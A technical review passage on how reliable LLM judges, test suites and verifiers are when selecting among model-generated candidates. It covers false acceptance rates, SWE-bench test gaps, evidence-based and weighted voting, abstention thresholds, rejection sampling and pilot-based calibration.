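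This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings, because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has a false acceptance rate of 2%, meaning that 2% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 100 programs, 10 correct ones and about 2 wrong ones pass, so roughly 15% of the passing programs are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and has a false acceptance rate of 30%. Then 90 correct programs and 3 wrong ones pass, so only about 3% of the passing programs are wrong, despite the higher false acceptance rate.

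A designer therefore has to remeasure a test suite, just like a judge, when the generator changes, even if the tests have not. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the designer measured a false acceptance rate of 1.5% with an old generator. On tasks that the new generator gets right 30% of the time, that rate implies a ceiling of 97%. But if the new generator's wrong programs pass 31% of the time, the ceiling is 58%.

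If a judge returns scores, moving its threshold can correct for the change. Iyengar reset the thresholds of 19 reward models so that each accepted 90% of correct answers from both a small and a large Llama model. The large model's wrong answers then passed no more often than the small model's. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to move, so its owner has to improve the tests.

### Recent coding agents

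Results on short exercises may not carry over to changes in large software projects. SWE-bench Verified includes such changes, but it runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these files don't necessarily cover everything a new patch affects.

Yu, Cao and colleagues measured the consequences for 30 leading agents, using patches collected up to the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write additional tests in two stages. In the first, it wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. In the second, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

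In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so twenty-five patches passed without doing the conversion. Those patches failed when a new test supplied a password of another type.

The scores also give an estimate of the original tests' false acceptance rate. The top agent failed the stronger tests on 37.8% of the tasks. On 16.6% of all tasks, its patch had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, so the original tests accepted about 44% of its wrong answers. For the 20 agents that originally ranked highest, the rate was between 27% and 44%. These agents are too similar in accuracy to show whether the rate rises with ability, and the estimate depends on the stronger tests being right.

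A patch can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. This is not a false acceptance rate, because a decision to merge involves more than correctness, but it shows how much a test suite can leave unchecked even when it works as intended.

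### Repairing a faulty test suite

A single test suite can also be a single point of failure. If the suite misses a fault, every candidate with that fault passes. A suite can also reject good work. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. *Vibe Coding* reports that 59.4% of them had material defects in the tests or the problem description. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI selected problems that the model struggled with, but the defective problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

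A test suite can also be a single point of failure, but its faults are easier to find and repair than a judge's. Anyone can read a test's input and expected result and run it again. Correcting a test fixes the problem for all later candidates without changing the other tests, whereas rewording a judge's instructions may change its verdicts on everything else.

*AuraForge* (2026) describes one such inspection, in which researchers read all 179 wrong verdicts from two sets of security tests, one written by people and one generated, and sorted them by cause. Several types of fault arose because the test's author had written it around one particular implementation. A developer can learn what to change from that finding, but often can't from a list of a judge's wrong verdicts. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, flaws in benchmarks are also easier to detect now than a short time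 ago.

To look for gaps in a test suite before a wrong candidate passes it, developers can deliberately break a working program, for example by changing < to >, and see whether any test fails. If none does, the suite may have a gap, although *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) notes that some changes make no difference to the expected results. The second stage of *SWE-ABS* is a more elaborate version of this method. With it, the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 251 tasks, up from 198.

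Repaired tests can be too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 sets required details specific to the reference solution, so they had to loosen or remove those requirements. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains that this is always a risk because an added test can reject correct programs, although it can't let more wrong ones through. In that project, generated tests lowered the false acceptance rate on 120 of 257 problems.

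The method in *SWE-ABS* also requires a solution known to be correct. A benchmark has one for every task, but a user who asks for a new feature does not. The project's existing tests can still show that a candidate breaks something that used to work, but not that the new feature does what the user wanted. Anthropic used such tests to filter patches for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Tasks without an external check

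Most domains have no check free of false acceptances, as Stroebl and colleagues note, and even programmers rarely have human-written tests for the code they request. No program can establish that an essay is insightful, that a summary gives the right emphasis, or that legal or medical advice suits the person asking. A forecast can be reliably checked only after the event. Checking a proposed experiment may mean running it, which can cost far more than generating the candidates.

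A program can still check parts of many of these tasks. It can count the words in a summary, add up the figures in a budget, or confirm that a quotation appears in the document a candidate cites. These checks can rule out a candidate, but they can't show that it is right. If they remove half of the wrong candidates and none of the correct ones, independently of the usual judge's errors, the precision ceiling rises from 66% to 79%. The judge still chooses among the remaining candidates, and it is the only check on whether an accurate quotation supports the argument built on it.

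## Limiting what the judge may decide

When no program or document can settle a question, a designer can still limit which answers the judge may overrule. The harm a judge does depends on this authority as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a vote gives the right answer to 60 questions out of 100, and at least one candidate is correct on 20 of the other 40. All 80 of these questions have both right and wrong candidates, and the judge picks a right one 70% of the time. If the judge decides every question, it corrects 14 wrong answers but replaces 18 right answers with wrong ones, so the system gets 56 right, fewer than with the vote alone. If the judge decides only when the vote is close, which happens on 10 of the 60 questions and 10 of the 20, it corrects 7 answers and replaces 3 right ones with wrong ones, so the system gets 64 right.

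### Overruling a vote only with evidence

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* proposes a rule that defaults to the answer chosen by vote. For questions about a set of documents, the system collects three answers: the vote's winner, the judge's choice, and a "repair" (a new answer that a model derives separately). A program then checks whether each answer appears word for word in the retrieved documents.

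| Vote's answer in the documents? | Judge's choice in the documents? | Repair in the documents? | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | vote's answer |
| no | yes | yes or no | judge's choice |
| no | no | yes | repair |
| no | no | no | vote's answer |

In the World Cup question, suppose most candidates answer Doha and the judge picks Dubai. If any retrieved document contains "Doha", the judge's choice has no effect. Dubai can win only if the documents contain "Dubai" but not "Doha".

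The paper presents this as the only way the judge can spoil a correct majority, but a wrong repair can also spoil one if the repair appears in the documents and the other two answers don't. The word-for-word check also rejects paraphrases. If most candidates correctly answer "United States" and the documents contain only "USA", the majority loses its protection.

Arithmetic questions have no documents to search, so a model instead derives its own numerical answer and checks it for consistency. The system ignores the judge's choice and returns the model's answer if the software can read it, or the vote's answer if it can't.

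In the tests, DeepSeek-R1-7B judged candidates from fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Selector | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Answer vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
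| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Evidence-based rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On GSM8K, the rule's leads over the first candidate and the vote are statistically significant, but its lead over the judge is not. These gains come from the separately derived answer, so they don't show that restricting the judge helps. On the 300 HotpotQA questions, only the rule's six-question lead over the vote is significant on an exact test.

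The 30-question test came after the rule was final and used questions that had played no part in developing it. But the percentages represent 4, 6, 3 and 8 correct answers, and none of the rule's leads is significant. The judge scored ten points below the vote, a difference of three questions. The two were almost equal on the larger HotpotQA set, so the small test can't establish that a judge with full authority is worse than a vote.

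In those 30 cases, the rule kept the majority answer 22 times, used the judge's choice four times and used a repair four times. Two of the eight replacements corrected a wrong answer, and the other six swapped one wrong answer for another. The rule never replaced a correct majority answer, but only six of the 30 majority answers were correct.

On the larger sets, the extra model calls took an average of 1.4 seconds per GSM8K question and 5 seconds per HotpotQA question. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* recommends that anyone who deploys a judge should record the default it has to beat, the evidence it needs to override that default, and how often its overrides help or hurt. That record would be useful with any of the rules in this section.

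### When the minority is right

Defaulting to the majority answer loses correct answers that only a few candidates give. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured how many of these a judge can recover. They stored 81,390 pools of eight candidates for 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the candidates and judged them. It ranked each pool by reading the candidates' reasoning without their final answers. The researchers then applied different selection rules to the same pools and rankings.

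Their combined rule is a vote in which candidates with a higher rank count for more. In a pool of k candidates, the candidate at position i, counting from zero, has the weight

(k − i)^t.

The answer with the largest total weight wins. With eight candidates and t = 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five candidates answer 21 and only three answer 15. If the judge ranks the 15s first, second and fourth, 15 wins by 138 to 66. If seven candidates answer 15 and the judge mistakenly ranks a lone 21 first, 15 still wins by 140 to 64.

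The exponent t therefore controls how much the judge influences the result. At t = 0 the rule is a plain vote. At t = 5 the top candidate in a pool of eight outweighs the other seven combined, so the judge alone determines the result.

| Selection rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 42.5% |
| Answer vote (t = 0) | 63.8% |
| Weighted vote (t = 2 to 4) | about 70.9% |
| Judge's top choice (t = 5) | 69.0% |

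Most of the weighted vote's gain over the plain vote came from choosing correct answers that were outnumbered. None of the questions came with documents, so the evidence-based rule would have returned the plain vote's answer every time and missed the whole gain.

Compared with the vote, letting the judge decide lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on questions where more than 62.5% of the stored candidates were correct. It raised accuracy by 6 points where fewer than 12.5% were correct but at least one was. The judge was not especially good at these questions, and where the fewest candidates were correct, it ranked wrong ones above correct ones more often than not. But a vote almost never returns an answer that so few candidates give, so even a weak judge can beat it.

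*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a trained verifier and pools of 32 candidates. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the verifier made selection errors in 3.1% of pools containing both right and wrong candidates, compared with 24.7% for a vote. Where most candidates were already correct, the verifier did not improve on the vote, and on GSM8K it did slightly worse.

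Larger pools can make the judge less useful. In the main experiment by Ji and colleagues, the judge's lead over the vote shrank from 13.5 points with two candidates to about zero with sixteen. With two candidates, a vote is no better than a random pick, because every disagreement is a tie. The judge's lead also depends on the generator. When Mimo v2.5 generated sixteen candidates without its reasoning mode, the vote was right 20% of the time and the judge's top choice 58%.

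The researchers' sampling method may exaggerate these gains. To get varied reasoning, they prompted the model to consider a particular answer option and varied the option across samples. This probably spread out the answers and weakened the vote. Designers who use ordinary sampling should expect the judge to help less unless a test shows otherwise.

All of these rules require matching answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) examines causal reasoning problems that have many valid answers and so may have no meaningful majority to use as a default. With eight candidates, a program that checked the logic of each answer selected a correct one 11.6 percentage points more often than the best general-purpose reward model tested.

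### Judging only the point of disagreement

A judge can also decide on a single step instead of a whole solution. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that works this way. It splits each candidate's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a single tree. Wherever the tree branches, the judge reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks a branch. If its confidence is low, the system keeps several branches and the judge compares the complete solutions at the end.

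In the counting puzzle, two candidate solutions might both start from the fact that the digits must add up to 5, but one then requires the first digit to be at least 1 and the other allows 0. The judge then has to decide only whether 023 is a three-digit number, so the rest of the wrong solution is less likely to sway its decision. However, the software has to detect where the solutions diverge. The two steps differ by one digit, so software that compares steps by meaning could merge them and miss the disagreement.

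Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on candidates from five systems in which small Llama and Qwen models work together. AgentAuditor was 0.7 to 5.7 points more accurate than a vote, depending on the system and the benchmark. On average across the four benchmarks, it was 1.5 to 2.2 points more accurate than an ordinary judge. It also used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge, because it didn't read every solution in full.

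On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, AgentAuditor found the correct answer in 82% of the cases where only a minority of candidates had it, compared with 73% for the ordinary judge. Where the majority was correct, the figures were 92% and 83%. The minority result for GSM8K is unreliable because the paper's table gives 65% against 7%, but its text describes a lead of about nine points.

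Part of the improvement came from how Yang and colleagues trained AgentAuditor's judge, which was on cases where the majority had been wrong. When they used a standard form of preference training instead, the lead over an ordinary judge on GSM8K shrank by 53–67% in the four systems they compared, so narrowing the judge's question can explain less than half of that lead. The gains over a vote were also smaller with stronger generators. With Qwen2.5-7B, they were 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K.

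### Returning nothing

If every candidate is bad, a vote or a ranking still returns one of them. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so their scores show which candidate is better but not whether any is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the option of rejecting both answers. They set the scale so that an answer with score R has a probability of e^R/(1 + e^R) of being preferable to no answer. An answer that scores above zero is therefore more likely to be acceptable than not.

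One test used a very small generator to complete film reviews and a separate model to define which reviews were acceptably positive. As the pool grew from one candidate to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable winners with scores above zero rose from 104 to 210.

A fixed threshold can't prevent this increase. Suppose that on hard prompts, where nearly all candidates are bad, 5% of candidates score above a threshold of zero. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. To keep the chance at 5% for the whole pool, the threshold must be high enough that only about 0.3% of candidates pass. Rho and Lee set thresholds this way. Their system generates 16 candidates and stops if the best scores above 0.60. Otherwise it generates 16 more and requires a score above 0.75.

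| Best candidate | Threshold of zero, 32 candidates | Rising threshold, up to 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, passed | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, withheld | 177 | 336 |

The rising threshold blocked 147 unacceptable answers but also 486 acceptable ones. That is worthwhile only if an unacceptable answer does more than 3.3 times as much harm as an acceptable answer does good. When Rho and Lee kept the threshold at zero and stopped after the first batch if any candidate passed, the system was 22% faster but let through 225 unacceptable answers.

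Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, turn this trade-off into a score. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and no answer earns zero. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so the system should answer only when p is above τ. A harm ratio of 3.3 corresponds to τ = 0.77.

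They tested this with one candidate per question from Qwen3-14B and averaged the results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Training a separate selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the same selector scored below a system that never answers, because its probability estimates did not transfer well enough from TriviaQA.

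Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee can take many labels. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) considers a designer who wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in m accepted examples would be 0.9^m, which falls below 10% at 22 examples. A single threshold chosen in advance therefore requires 22 accepted examples without an error. If the designer tries 20 thresholds, the allowed 10% chance of a false guarantee is divided equally among them, and the requirement rises to 51 accepted examples without an error. If 5% of the accepted examples are wrong, the designer needs about 195 of them.

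Balaji also found that a threshold set on single answers can fail in best-of-n selection. With 32 candidates, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four model and score combinations for which the method had issued a threshold. A designer should therefore set the threshold on winning answers from pools of the size the system will use.

### Trying again

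A system that rejects all its candidates can generate more. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), several copies of a model vote on one answer at a time. If too few approve it, the generator writes another.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's reply was wrong 62% of the time. A single checker approved 73% of correct replies and 21% of wrong ones. If a reply needs approval from at least three of six independent checkers, the binomial formula implies that 95% of correct replies and 10.6% of wrong ones pass. Out of 100 replies, about 36 correct ones and 6.6 wrong ones would pass, so 15.5% of accepted replies would be wrong.

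The experiment came very close to this, with 15.6% of 1,000 accepted replies wrong. It took 2,405 attempts and cost 6.6 times as much as giving the first reply unchecked. The paper says four approvals were required, but its predictions match its formula only with three. With four, the formula gives an error rate of 3.7%.

Retrying until an answer passes brings the system to its precision ceiling, here about 84%. Only better checkers or a stricter vote can raise that ceiling. Watts and Sokol prove that stricter voting can make errors as rare as desired if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. A wrong answer that every checker approves, like the faulty interval program that Claude Opus gave full marks, violates this condition.

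The condition is also hard to verify. Watts and Sokol project, from at most 100 sampled replies, that reaching an error rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked reply. If the generator writes a persuasive wrong answer once in a thousand tries, a sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Regeneration also makes some users wait much longer than others, because each new attempt starts after the last one fails. In this test, 58% of attempts failed, so if attempts are independent, about 7% of requests would need more than five. Harder prompts would take longer, so a practical system needs a limit on attempts, after which it returns nothing or passes the request to a person.

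### Choosing the limits from a labelled pilot

The right amount of filtering depends on the number of candidates. With one coding attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, filtering cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the best policy was to ignore the judge. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more, because with more attempts a rejected correct patch was more likely to have a correct replacement.

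Iyengar chooses such settings from a pilot sample of candidates whose correctness and judge scores are known. The method uses this sample to estimate how often the generator is right and how often the judge accepts right and wrong candidates. It then predicts the success rate of each setting and picks the setting with the highest rate. To test the method, Iyengar fitted it on half the tasks and applied it to the other half. The table shows how far each policy fell short of the best threshold in hindsight on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over pools of 1 to 16 attempts.

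| Policy | Average shortfall, in points |
|---|---|
| Pilot, with judge error rates that vary by issue | 0.33 |
| Pilot, with one average pair of error rates | 2.36 |
| Always require a score of 0.5 | 2.62 |
| Never use the judge | 3.58 |

A pilot using average error rates did barely better than a fixed threshold. It wrongly chose the strictest option for 16 attempts because it did not account for the judge's greater leniency on easy issues.

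Across all the tasks, which included mathematics, science questions and code, Iyengar's plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Always using the strongest generator lost about 12 points on MATH, in a test with a simulated judge. The smallest budgets were too small for one answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the smallest, the plan used three answers from the 8-billion-parameter version and was right 36% of the time. A fixed rule that suited the task sometimes matched or slightly beat the plan.

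The plan can work well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. If two settings have true success rates of 60% and 58%, and the plan predicts 70% and 68%, it still picks the better one. In the MATH test, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen settings fell only 0.54 points short.

The pilots were large for work that people must grade. Iyengar normally used 32 labelled candidates for each calibration task, or about 8,000 answers for half of MATH-500. A program can grade those against known answers, but having an expert grade 8,000 legal opinions would be expensive. The pilot also has to resemble later use. When Iyengar used the oldest coding agents to forecast how many issues newer ones would solve, small pilots gave estimates that were far too low.

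In the coding test, returning the patch with the highest score beat every threshold when there were two or more attempts. But this comparison counts a missing patch and a wrong patch as equally bad. If a wrong patch does more harm than none, the plan should subtract that harm from each setting's predicted success before ranking the settings. A strict threshold might then rank first even with a single attempt.
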